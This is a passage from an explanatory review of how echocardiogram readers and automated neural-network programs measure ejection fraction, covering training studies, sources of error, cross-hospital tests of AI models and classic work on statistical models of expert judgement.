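The decline looks smaller in points than in percentages because training lowered the average EF, and the same spread is a larger percentage of a smaller number. The lower EF probably explains the rest of the decline at hospital C. A volume error of a given percentage shifts a low EF more than a high one, and C's sonographers agreed on the volumes at least as well as before. Hospital E's sonographers did become less consistent. The variation in their full volumes rose from 10.8% to 16.7%, and in their empty volumes from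 14.3% to 23.0%. Nabeshima and colleagues suggest that three months was too short for some sonographers to apply a new habit confidently in every case.

They also conclude that voluntary practice helps, but their data do not show this clearly. The 47% of sonographers who practised were already better at measuring the full volume before the training, with 54% of their measurements within 30 ml of MRI, compared with 37% for the others. Afterwards, both groups were at 54%. Those who practised may simply have been keener.

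Another weakness is that the expert who taught the lessons had also measured the MRI scans. The sonographers therefore learned to match one person's reading of MRI, and a different reader might have taught them to draw a slightly different line.

Nabeshima and colleagues did not test how long the improvement lasted. Daubert, Yow and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Improvement Implementation*, describe a cycle in which a laboratory tests its readers, reviews their differences, retrains them and tests them again. Readers pass when at least 80% of the comparisons between them fall within a preset difference. After retraining, all five readers in the first group passed on every measurement, and they passed again a year later. Like Johri's, this programme tested agreement between readers, not accuracy.

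### Tracing, looking again and redrawing

Readers also correct themselves without a teacher. For example, a reader watches the loops and estimates an EF of around 50%, then traces the four outlines, and the software calculates 38%. The reader replays the loop to find out why the numbers differ and sees that the frame chosen for the fullest ventricle came slightly too late. Choosing the right frame raises the EF to 42%, and extending the outline of the full ventricle, which had stopped short of the apex, raises it to 47%. The reader stops there because 47% is close enough to the first estimate.

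This check works well for catching large errors. A wrong frame, a missed apex or an outline that cuts across a ridge can shift the EF by several points, and a reader who suspects such a mistake can easily find it in the stored loop. According to Cardiovascular Business, the professional societies in the United States and Europe recommend using a visual estimate to confirm a measured EF, but not to replace it.

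The check also misses some errors, because the reader looks for them only when the measured EF differs from the visual estimate. If the same wrong frame had produced an EF of 50%, the reader would have accepted it. And if the visual estimate is wrong, redrawing can make a good tracing less accurate.

A simple model shows what this does to the numbers. Let *V* be the visual estimate, *S* the EF from a first tracing and *k* the share of the gap between them that the reader closes by redrawing. The final tracing is

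$$C = S + k\,(V - S)$$

and the remaining difference between the visual estimate and the final tracing is (1 − *k*)(*V* − *S*). Suppose that the visual estimate has a typical error of 8 points and the first tracing one of 6 points, and that the two errors are independent.

| Share of the gap closed | Typical difference between eye and final tracing | Typical error of the final tracing |
|---|---|---|
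| None | 10 points | 6 points |
| Half | 5 points | 5 points |
| Four fifths | 2 points | 6.5 points |
| All | 0 points | 8 points |

The more a reader redraws a tracing, the more closely it agrees with the same reader's visual estimate, but accuracy improves only up to a point and then gets worse. Close agreement between the two is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Redrawing could explain the small average difference between them in the STICH trial, 2.7 points.

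The model supports Gudmundsson and colleagues' view that the visual impression makes tracings more precise, but only if the reader makes moderate corrections and the errors in the visual estimate and the tracing are independent. When one person estimates and traces the same images, the two results will usually share some errors, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller than in the table.

How much readers redraw their tracings in practice is unclear. The study by Knackstedt and colleagues doesn't show this, because none of its doctors traced with the calculated EF showing. Other evidence is indirect. Nabeshima and colleagues report that readers in Daubert's laboratory agreed very well on the EF even before training but needed training to agree on the full volume. They take this as a sign that readers in one laboratory share a visual standard and steer their tracings toward it.

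Their own data show the same pattern. At hospital C before training, the sonographers' full and empty volumes varied by 14% and 17.6%. If those errors had been unrelated, the spread in EF would have been about 11 points, but it was about 5. Steering the tracings toward an expected EF would explain this, but so would a consistent tracing habit. A sonographer who traces both outlines too tightly gets two volumes that are too small but a nearly correct EF. To separate the two explanations, the same readers would have to trace the same images twice, once with the EF hidden and once with it showing.

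### Do readers get the feedback that builds intuition?

Daniel Kahneman studied how judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied fire commanders who make good decisions without comparing options. They worked together for several years on when to trust expert intuition, expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. It gives two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal".

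Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. They could recognise infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any reliable public sign of a future price would already have changed the current price.

Reading an echocardiogram meets the first condition well. A weak ventricle shrinks less and its walls thicken less, and poor images make these cues harder to see but not misleading. Students could learn to grade hearts from about 56 cases, which also suggests that the cues can be learned.

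Routine practice usually doesn't meet the second condition. At eight to ten studies a day, a cardiologist takes three or four days to read 30 studies, the number in Thavendiranathan's training set, but normally learns the MRI result for few of them. Those results may arrive days or weeks later. They also aren't unequivocal, since tracing and MRI differed by 7.3 points on average in STICH and part of that difference came from MRI.

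Quality checks mostly show whether readers agree with each other, not whether they are right. The British Society of Echocardiography (2025), for example, recommends yearly audits and exercises in which staff report the same scans again. A hospital whose readers all read 10 points high could pass a check of agreement every year. Quality programmes are also recommended in the United States, but Cleveland Clinic's *Bringing Consistency and Reproducibility to the Echo Lab* notes that each laboratory decides whether to adopt one and that no performance measures are required.

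Self-correction can make the feedback misleading. Kahneman and Klein call environments that teach wrong intuitions "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. His hunches came true because he spread the disease himself by examining patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. Echocardiography has a much milder version of this problem. A reader who estimates 50%, redraws a tracing until it gives 47% and then remembers that the measurement confirmed the estimate becomes more confident without learning anything about the heart.

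Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people cannot tell which of their intuitions come from skill. This was true of Cole's readers, whose own ratings of image quality barely predicted how far their readings were from the group's.

### A ceiling, or poor calibration?

Cole and colleagues concluded that the method itself limits how well readers can do, and skill can't raise that limit much. They suspect that other studies got better results because their experts were not blinded and read cases chosen as good examples. The training studies partly support this view. Akinboboye's readers stopped improving after 40 cases, and nearly half of the estimates by Thavendiranathan's readers were still off by more than 5 points. In the five hospitals, the overall spread in EF hardly changed, falling from 6.6 to 6.3 points.

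The other view is that readers are poorly calibrated and could do better if they learned the right answers. The results from the five hospitals also support this view. Before training, the hospitals' average EFs for the same patients ranged from 44% to 55%, while MRI gave 41%, and a single round of feedback removed most of the error. Readers of MRI also improve with training, although their images are much clearer. Wood and colleagues cite a fall in between-reader variability of the EF from 7.2% to 3.7%. In *Improved reproducibility of LV volumetry and infarct size measurement*, four inexperienced MRI readers differed from two experienced ones by 5.6% on average before training and 2.0% afterwards. The scatter of their differences fell much less, from 8.1% to 6.5%.

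Feedback therefore seems to correct a consistent error more easily than it reduces scatter. In Cole's study, removing every consistent difference between readers would have cut the spread by about 35%. Thavendiranathan's programme cut variability by 19%, roughly half as much. Johri's cut it by 40%, slightly more than the 35% limit, perhaps because the new cases were easier or the readers also became steadier.

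The rest of the variation comes from readers disagreeing with their own readings, and the trials provide little evidence that feedback reduces it. Clearer images might reduce it, since contrast agent roughly halved the variability between readers in Hoffmann's study without any training. A laboratory that consistently reads 9 points too high, as Nabeshima's sonographers did, would gain more from reviewing a few dozen cases with MRI results.

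## How do automated programs measure the same images, and how large are their errors?

Segmentation programs imitate a reader who traces outlines on the image, while direct regression is closer to a visual estimate. Both designs use neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on examples to match answers supplied by people.

### Outlining the ventricle

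An examination contains dozens of clips, so a segmentation program usually begins with a network that picks out the four-chamber and two-chamber views. A second network then gives every pixel in each frame a probability of belonging to the cavity. The edge of the high-probability region replaces the hand-drawn line. Ordinary software then finds the frames where this region is largest and smallest and applies the method of discs.

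Developers usually score the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the program's shape and the human's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1, and good programs score about 0.92 for the left ventricle. A program can score 0.92 even when its outline lies wholly inside the human's and encloses 15% less area.

A cardiologist can look at the outline and, in some commercial products, redraw it. But an error in one step can carry over to the next. *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* was an early argument for predicting the EF in one step, because separate steps for finding the frames and outlining the ventricle add variance. The network in that study still predicted the EF less well than it predicted either volume, and it did not surpass human readers.

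### From video to number

In direct regression, the network receives a short clip as a stack of frames. Its early layers apply small filters that respond to edges and to changes between neighbouring frames. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas and longer periods, and the last layer takes a weighted sum to predict the EF. During training, developers supply clips with recorded EFs but don't need to mark the ventricle, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded EFs.

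As with a visual estimate, there is no outline to check, which *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* counts as an obstacle to trust.

Direct regression can also use views that the disc formula can't. In *Learning from Scarce Labels*, Gao, Yurk and Abu-Mostafa (2026) predicted EF from the parasternal long-axis view, which sonographers record from beside the breastbone and can often get more easily at the bedside. Few public videos of this view come with an EF, so they trained one network on four-chamber videos and used its estimates as training labels for parasternal videos from the same examinations. The mean absolute error was 6.86 points, within the 6 to 7 points they cite for four-chamber programs. Averaging the estimates from the two views lowered the error to 6.37.

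### EchoNet-Dynamic

EchoNet-Dynamic, developed at Stanford by Ouyang, He and colleagues, contains both designs (*Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function*, 2020). The group also released its data, 10,030 four-chamber videos, each from a different patient, and other developers still test their programs on them. According to *SLIViT*, a sonographer obtained each EF and a senior echocardiographer verified it. The Stanford group used 7,465 videos for training, 1,288 for tuning and 1,277 for the final test.

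The segmentation network learned from human tracings of only two frames per video, at end-diastole and end-systole, but it outlines the ventricle in every frame. The outlined area rises and falls with each heartbeat, marking where each beat begins and ends. *A Robust and Data-Efficient Deep Learning Model for Cardiac Assessment without Segmentation* explains that the program uses the outlines to select clips of the cardiac cycle for the regression network. The regression network estimates EF from these clips, so the outlines affect only the clips' timing.

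*Investigating Deep Learning Models for Ejection Fraction Estimation from Echocardiography Videos* (Saranyan and Saha, 2025) reports a mean absolute error of 4.1 points for the program and a root-mean-square error of 5.3. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The invented cardiologist in the first section's table, with errors of −1, +5, −1, +5 and +2 points, has a mean absolute error of 2.8 and a root-mean-square error of 3.3. When errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about four fifths of the root-mean-square error.

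The EFs in the dataset have a mean of 55.8% and a standard deviation of 12.4 points. A program that estimated 55.8% for every patient would have a root-mean-square error of 12.4 points, and EchoNet-Dynamic's is a bit less than half of that. This was a large improvement over earlier programs. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiography for Systolic Function Assessment* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists a fully automatic program from 2018 that had a mean absolute error of 9.7 points on a different set of patients.

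### Newer programs and other hospitals

Developers have since moved to foundation models, large networks that learn general features from large archives of echocardiograms and can then be used for many tasks. EchoCLIP, one of the first, analyzed still frames. *Vision–language foundation model for echocardiogram interpretation* reports that EchoCLIP's EF error was 8.4 points at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where its developers trained it, and 7.1 points at Stanford.

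EchoPrime works from video and uses every view. Vukadinovic, Chiu and colleagues, in *Comprehensive echocardiogram evaluation with view primed vision language AI*, published in Nature in February 2026, trained it on 12,124,168 videos from 275,442 examinations at Cedars-Sinai and the cardiologists' reports. The network learned to turn videos and reports into strings of numbers, so that a video's numbers are more similar to those of its own report than to those of unrelated reports. For a new examination, the program identifies the view in each video, finds the old reports whose numbers match best and combines their contents, giving more weight to the views that matter for each part of the heart. Its EF estimate therefore comes from the reports of earlier patients whose hearts looked similar.

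PanEcho, developed at Yale and described in *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (2025), uses direct regression. One network produces 39 findings and measurements at once from any view, and the program averages its predictions over all the videos in an examination.

Programs often do worse on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested EchoNet-Dynamic and PanEcho on 4,010 four-chamber videos from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compared the results with the hospital's biplane tracings. The table shows the mean absolute errors, in points, from this test and from the programs' developers.

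| Program | Training hospital | Other hospitals | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 4.1 | not given here | 6.6 |
| EchoCLIP | 8.4 | 7.1 | not given here |
| PanEcho | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| EchoPrime | 4.8 | 4.1 (Stanford), 4.5 (Kaiser Permanente), 6.5 (Chang Gung, Taiwan) | 6.2 |

The programs differ greatly in design and amount of training data, yet their errors at Beth Israel are within half a point of one another. Gao and colleagues, who also used examinations from this hospital, had errors of 6.4 to 6.9 points. The table can't be used to rank the programs because the tests covered different sets of patients and took the reference EFs from different records. But the similar results suggest that much of the error comes from the patients and the reference. The patients in this archive had been in the emergency department or intensive care, where good images are hard to get,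 and errors in the hospital's tracings are counted as the program's.

Estimates from a single video are also noisier than estimates from a whole examination. When Kabra and colleagues averaged the estimates from all of a patient's four-chamber videos, the errors were 6.1 points for EchoNet-Dynamic and 5.8 for PanEcho in the fifth of patients they had set aside for testing.

Both programs overestimated EF in weak hearts. Kabra and colleagues fitted a line to the difference between EchoNet-Dynamic's EF and the traced EF. The line crosses zero at an EF of 56%, almost exactly the average in the program's training data. Where the two values average 35%, the program's EF on the fitted line is about 7 points higher than the traced EF, for example 38.5% versus 31.5%. A patient with those values would qualify for a defibrillator based on the tracing but not on the program's estimate.

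This pull toward the middle follows from the training, because a network trained to minimize squared error does best on an ambiguous image by predicting a value closer to that of a typical heart. Part of the gap may also come from the tracings. If a tracing was too low by chance, a correct program would look too high.

The most recent comparison, *EchoAlign* (Aly, Taratynova and colleagues, November 2026), tested a new foundation model of the same name against five others, including EchoPrime and PanEcho. The study kept each model fixed and used labelled examples to fit a linear formula that converted its output into an EF. EchoPrime had the lowest root-mean-square errors on a private collection from 18 centres (4.8 points) and on the Beth Israel archive (6.7), while EchoJEPA had the lowest on the Stanford videos (6.5). EchoAlign, which was best overall at recognising diseases, had errors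 of 5.0, 7.9 and 7.4 respectively.

On the Stanford videos, the 2020 program still does better than these fixed models, with an error of 5.3 points. It had an advantage because its developers trained all of it on EFs from that hospital, but the comparison shows how little the EF error has fallen in six years. Vukadinovic and colleagues report that EchoPrime explains 2% more of the variation in EF than EchoNet-Dynamic does. Saranyan and Saha trained other video networks from scratch on the Stanford data in 51 experiments, and their lowest error was 6.79 points. The newer programs' main improvement is that they also assess valves and other chambers.

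### Do outlines help a video model?

Because EF is defined by two volumes, a network that predicts it from video should presumably do better when it also receives the outline of the ventricle. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues tested this on the Stanford data by starting with a modern video network that had no outlines, then trying four ways of adding information about the ventricle's shape or timing.

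| Version | Mean absolute error | Share of EF variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 4.11 points | 0.803 |
| Program-drawn outline as an extra input | 4.46 points | 0.766 |
| Training clips chosen to include the fullest and emptiest frames | 4.49 points | 0.773 |
| Extra task of predicting the ventricle's area at those frames | 4.23 points | 0.791 |
| Extra task of deriving the EF from the predicted areas | 4.24 points | 0.792 |

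None of the four helped. The best version used only video, with more varied training images, and had a mean absolute error of 4.08 points and a root-mean-square error of 5.39. The network design that Ouyang's group used in 2020 had errors of 4.01 and 5.32 in the same test, a negligible difference. When the researchers supplied the human outlines instead, the network's predictions explained 97% of the variation, but only because the recorded EFs came from those same outlines.

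Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues explain the failure with a "segmentation ceiling", an outline accuracy that a program has to reach before its outlines can be of use. They apply the error formula from the section on tracing to a heart with an EF of 60%. For outlines to help, they argue, the EF error that the outlines cause must be smaller than the video network's own error. They set that error at 4.1 points and solve for the error in the outlines:

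$$0.4 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.52)} = 4.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 10.5\%$$

The outlines had an area error of 13.8%, which gives an ejection fraction error of 5.4 points. From this, the researchers conclude that the program was clearly above the ceiling.

The comparison is uneven, though, because 5.4 is a standard deviation and 4.1 is a mean absolute error, which is always smaller for the same set of errors. The comparable figure for the video network is its root-mean-square error, 5.39 points. Using that figure in the equation gives a break-even error of 13.8%, the same as the program's error. By the paper's formula, the outlines were therefore about as good a source of EF as the video.

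A second simplification has the opposite effect and makes the estimated EF error too small, because the formula needs errors in volume and 13.8% is an error in area. If an outline is too large by the same proportion in every direction, a 13.8% error in area becomes an error of about 21% in volume. If only the width is wrong, the volume error is about 28%, because the disc formula squares the width when it has just one view. With the same correlation between the two frames, the EF error would be 8 to 11 points instead of 5.4. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues acknowledge that using areas understates the problem. Their conclusion that these outlines are too rough to compete with the video still holds, but because of the larger volume errors, which their main calculation leaves out.

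The criterion is also too strict in principle, because a measurement less accurate than the existing one can still add information if it makes different errors. Experiments have to settle whether it does here, and only one of the four gave the network the program's outlines. The two extra tasks used areas from human tracings, so the program's 13.8% error can't explain why they failed. More likely, the network was already extracting the area from the video.

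Adding the segmentation program's outlines as an input made the video network worse, although a network can learn to ignore an input that doesn't help. One possible reason is that the segmentation program had trained on the same videos. Its outlines would then have been more accurate on the training videos than on the test videos, and the video network would have learned to rely on them too much. The data come from one hospital and one view, and more accurate outlines or a second view could change the result.

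Automated outlines of the ventricle have improved little since 2020. EchoNet-Dynamic scored a Dice coefficient of 0.92, and Aly and colleagues report 0.917 for the cavity on the same dataset. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes SonoBase, a segmentation program trained on 456,963 ultrasound images of many organs. SonoBase needs a person to mark the ventricle with a click or a box. The EF calculated from its outlines had an error of 6.63% and put 13% of patients on the wrong side of the threshold for a defibrillator. Two general-purpose segmentation programs misplaced between 18% and 42% of patients.

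### Commercial software in a working laboratory

The programs described so far read stored videos. *Single-Site Experience with an Automated Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sveric, Botan and colleagues, 2023) instead tested a commercial segmentation program, LVivo Seamless, on patients as they came for examinations at the heart centre in Dresden. The study enrolled 1,083 consecutive patients, excluding those in intensive care or the emergency ward. Three experienced cardiologists scanned the patients and traced the ventricles with the biplane method before the program processed the same images.

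The cardiologists could trace 1,007 of the hearts. The program found both apical views and calculated an EF without help in 675 of these (67%), and a doctor had to start it by hand in the others. Both measurements were available for 889 patients. The share that the program handled alone rose to 81% over ten weeks, because the cardiologists had learned to record images that suited it. The program took a median of 258 seconds and the cardiologists 171, although the program ran in the background.

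The program's EF was on average 4.5 points lower than the cardiologists', with limits of agreement from 17.6 points lower to 8.7 points higher. Its volumes were larger by 12 ml when the ventricle was full and 11 ml after it contracted, which is enough to explain the lower EF. For example, if the cardiologists measured 120 and 48 ml, an EF of 60%, the program would measure 132 and 59 ml, an EF of 55%.

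The study had no MRI, so it can't show which readings were more accurate. Hand tracings usually underestimate volumes, and Nabeshima's sonographers overestimated EF by 9 points before training, so the lower readings may well have been better. The readings differed most in patients with poor images, where a human tracer has to guess most.

Another commercial program, from Caption Health, had similar scatter. Zhang and colleagues report a bias of 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 6.4 in 67 patients, which gives limits of agreement of about −10 to +15 points. The Dresden figures correspond to a standard deviation of 6.7.

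### The same clip and a new scan

A program of this kind gives the same EF every time it processes the same clip, because its weights are fixed after training. Sveric and colleagues put its variability on identical images at 0%, while Cole's cardiologists had an error of about 5.4 points from one viewing to the next. The EF for a scan can still change if the program picks a clip at random from a long recording, as some video programs do, or if the software is updated.

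Zero variability on a stored clip shows only that the software contains no random step. A follow-up scan always gives the program a new clip with different pixels, and remeasuring the same clip doesn't show whether a small change in the image shifts the EF by half a point or by ten.

Sveric and colleagues had another cardiologist scan 40 of their patients again on the same day, with no change in treatment. The program's two EFs differed by 1.5 points on average, and the hand-traced EFs by 3.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single measurement has a typical error of about 1.3 points for the program and 3.1 for the cardiologists. A change between two visits would have to exceed about 4 points with the program, or about 9 with hand tracing, to fall outside the range expected from rescanning alone.

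This is good evidence that the program is more consistent, but its advantage over a single careful reader is probably smaller, because a different person traced the second scan and the 3.5 points therefore include disagreement between readers. The sample is also small, and the cardiologists had practised recording images for the program.

Steadiness is also compatible with large errors. The program and the cardiologists differed with a standard deviation of 6.7 points across patients, and the errors that change from scan to scan account for only a small part of that:

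$$\sqrt{6.7^2 - 1.3^2 - 3.1^2} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

This remainder is disagreement that would recur at the next scan of the same patient. The program always measures well above the tracing for some hearts and well below it for others, and repeated scans can't show whether the program or the tracing is wrong. A program that pulls uncertain cases toward the average will also have misleadingly good test-retest figures, since one that answered 55% for everyone would have perfect figures.

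A program's answer doesn't vary when it measures the same images again, so repeat measurements can't show how uncertain it is. Developers have instead tried to make programs estimate their own error. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues trained a version of their network to predict an error for each EF. The resulting ranges should have contained about 95% of the recorded EFs but contained only 74%. After the researchers widened the ranges by a fixed factor, they contained 93%. The predicted errors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual errors, and adding the error estimate to the network raised its mean absolute error to 4.49 points. Predicted errors were larger for weaker hearts, which were rarer in the training data.

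## How can a program trained on human readings be better than its teachers?

A network that learns EF from cardiologists' readings can become more accurate than any one of them, because training averages many readings, so errors that vary between readings partly cancel. The network still learns any errors that all the readers share.

### What training averages out

The analysis of Cole's readers divided an estimate into the average *m* that all readers would give, one reader's consistent departure *b* and the error *e* of a single viewing. The average can itself be wrong, so *m* is the true EF, *T*, plus a shared bias, *B*. A training label is then

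$$y = T + B + b + e$$

Suppose four scans look alike to the network and carry the labels 38%, 45%, 49% and 52%. The network has to give all four the same answer, *f*, and training pushes it toward the *f* that makes the sum of the squared differences smallest. That happens where the derivative is zero:

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The program's best answer is the average label, 46%. If the true EF of all four hearts is 42%, the labels are off by 4, 3, 7 and 10 points, an average of 6, and the program is off by 4.

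With only four labels, part of that error could be due to chance. The spread of Cole's readers was 8.3 points, so the average of 25 labels from 25 readers would have a random error of 8.3/√25, or about 1.7 points. Averaging more labels would not reduce the bias the readers share.

A segmentation network similarly learns how often readers count each pixel as cavity, and it draws the outline roughly where half of them would include the pixel. If most readers follow the inner tips of the muscular ridges instead of the compact muscle behind them, the program will too.

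How well the readers' errors cancel depends on how a hospital produces its labels. If one laboratory labels every scan, its habits become part of *B*. If a cardiologist who reads low handles most of the intensive care patients, the network can learn to read low on images that look like they came from intensive care. A network with millions of weights can also memorise the errors in a few thousand labels, so developers test it on examinations they have set aside and stop training when the error on those stops falling.

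A program trained on human readings can at best match a large panel of its teachers. Such a panel is much better than one cardiologist if the teachers' errors are mostly random, but hardly better if they all make the same mistake.

### Models of human judges

Psychologists found this effect long before neural networks could read images. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better every time. Dawes gives an example from his own university in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A formula that combined test scores, grades and the selectivity of a student's college correlated at 0.38 with the ratings that professors later gave their graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19, although that figure is based on only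 23 students.

Those formulas were fitted to known outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments could beat the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the weighted sums and the psychologists' ratings with the patients' diagnoses.

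Of the models, 86% did better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79% still did better. The advantage was small, with the typical model's ratings correlating at 0.31 with the diagnoses and the typical psychologist's at 0.28.

An equation shows where the difference comes from:

$$r_{judge} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{model} = G\,R_e$$

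*R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis (0.46). *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings (0.77), and *G* is how closely that sum agrees with the best one (0.68). *C* measures how much insight there is in the psychologist's departures from their own weighted sum (0.08). The model's correlation with the diagnosis is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.29, close to the observed figure. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's correlation by 0.07, and insight that the model lacked raised it by 0.05.

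Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35. A model of that average did no better (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But a simple formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Much of the gap between 0.35 and 0.44 is error the psychologists shared, which neither averaging nor modelling could remove. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges who share misconceptions will reproduce those misconceptions.

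Dawes reports that one critic, Holt, faulted details of the studies and suggested that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgement. The second objection matters less for EF, where the task is to estimate a number. In an apparent counterexample from 1976, Libby had 43 loan officers use five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models built from their judgements, and 77% of the officers beat their models. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers. This reversal suggests that the difference between expert and model was small either way.

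Dawes also limits his claim to cases where the expert and the formula use the same codable information. He says experts know what to look for but are worse at combining what they find. In a study by Einhorn, doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' feature scores did.

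Unlike these models, a video network finds the features itself and does not have to combine them as a weighted sum. It can therefore learn some of the insight that Goldberg's models missed, as well as more complicated mistakes that readers share.

### Why agreement with readers says little

Developers usually test a program against a human reading, so the measured difference includes the reader's errors as well as the program's. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so even a perfect program would typically differ by 6 points from a reader whose typical error is 6 points.

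| Program's own error | Typical difference from the reader |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.0 points |
| 3 points | 6.7 points |
| 6 points | 8.5 points |
| 9 points | 10.8 points |

Two readers who each have an error of 6 points differ from each other by 8.5 points. Even a perfect program would differ from such a reader by 6 points, and a program that differs by 6.7 has an error of about 3 points, half the reader's. Describing that program as "within human variability" wrongly suggests that it is only about as good as a person.

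An error of 6 points is realistic. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reread stored examinations from Cedars-Sinai. In the 1,755 examinations where they started from a sonographer's tracing, the new EF differed from the originally reported EF by 7.2 points on average. The root-mean-square difference was 9.5 points, which implies an error of about 6.7 points in each reading if both were equally good. A perfect program tested against single readings like these would have a mean absolute error of about 5 points. EchoNet-Dynamic and its successors had mean absolute errors of 4 to 7 points at most hospitals.

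If several people have read the same scans independently, we can calculate the program's error, which in the example is √(6.7² − 8.5²/2), or 3 points. This calculation fails when the program and the readers share a bias, because the bias cancels out when their readings are compared. Suppose the readers are all 9 points too high on average, as Nabeshima's sonographers were before training, and have a random error of 6 points. A program that has learned this bias and has a random error of 3 points still differs from them by 6.7 points, but it is typically 9.5 points from the truth. An unbiased program with the same random error would differ from the readers by 11.2 points and look worse than a human.

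### Consensus readings and MRI

Developers can reduce random error by averaging several independent readings. If five readers each have a random error of 6 points, their average has a random error of 6/√5, or about 2.7. Compared with that average, the program with a 3-point error would differ by 4.0 points and another single reader by 6.6. This separates the two much more clearly than comparison with a single reader, which gives differences of 6.7 and 8.5.

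A consensus reached by discussion is less useful, because one confident reader can sway the others. *MITEA* (Zhao, Ferdian and colleagues, 2023) describes a public set of three-dimensional ultrasound images for which three experts agreed on the outlines only after several revisions and discussions. Averaging also leaves the shared bias in place. In a consensus of Knackstedt's 42 doctors, for example, the majority would have outvoted the eight who traced widest, whose volumes may have been the most accurate.

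Zhao and colleagues trained a network on outlines derived from MRI instead of outlines drawn by ultrasound readers. They scanned 134 people with three-dimensional ultrasound and MRI within two hours, built a model of each ventricle from the MRI, and aligned it with the ultrasound images to provide the training outline. They trained the network on 107 of these people and tested it on the other 27. An expert also analysed the test images with commercial software. The table gives each method's average difference from MRI and the standard deviation of the differences.

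| Measurement | Network | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Full volume | −9 ± 16 ml | −21 ± 19 ml |
| Empty volume | −1 ± 10 ml | −11 ± 13 ml |
| EF | −2 ± 5 points | +2 ± 6 points |

The network removed more than half of the usual underestimate of the full volume and nearly all of the underestimate of the empty volume. It was about as accurate as the expert for EF, because the expert's volume errors partly cancelled out. But its EF estimates varied less between recordings of the same person. Two estimates had to differ by more than 5 points to fall outside its expected variation, compared with 9 points for the expert.

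The test favoured the network somewhat, because one person analysed all the MRI scans and aligned all the outlines. Unlike the expert, the network had learned that person's way of drawing the ventricle. The sample was also small and came from one centre and one make of machine.

MRI readings contain human error too. *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Davies, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to treat an expert or a consensus as the truth. The researchers judged their MRI program mainly by whether it gave the same answer twice. Three trainees outlined the ventricle in scans of 1,923 patients, and an expert corrected the outlines. When the trained program drew an impossible shape, the researchers often traced the mistake to a bad outline in the training data, corrected that outline and trained again, which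 is partly why the program improved on its teachers.

For the test, 109 people had two MRI scans, leaving the scanner in between. The coefficient of variation of the EF between the two scans was 4.2% for the program and 6.0% for three clinicians. A commercial program did much worse, at 10.4%, so automation alone does not guarantee repeatable measurements. In *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements*, a different program was no more repeatable than manual measurement in 46 people scanned twice on the same day.

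Repeatability doesn't show whether a program draws the border in the right place. *Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation* compared a program that draws a smooth border with one that follows the muscular ridges, again in 109 people scanned twice. The two programs' EFs were about equally repeatable, and both were more repeatable than the clinicians'.

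### Survival as a test

Readings can be tested against patient outcomes without treating any human reading as the truth. A weak heart raises the risk of death, and random error in the EF weakens the measured link between the two. If true EFs have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 6 points multiplies the correlation with any outcome by 10/√136, or 0.86, and an error of 3 points multiplies it by 10/√109, or 0.96. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.26 with the 6-point error and 0.29 with the 3-point error. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes thousands of patients.

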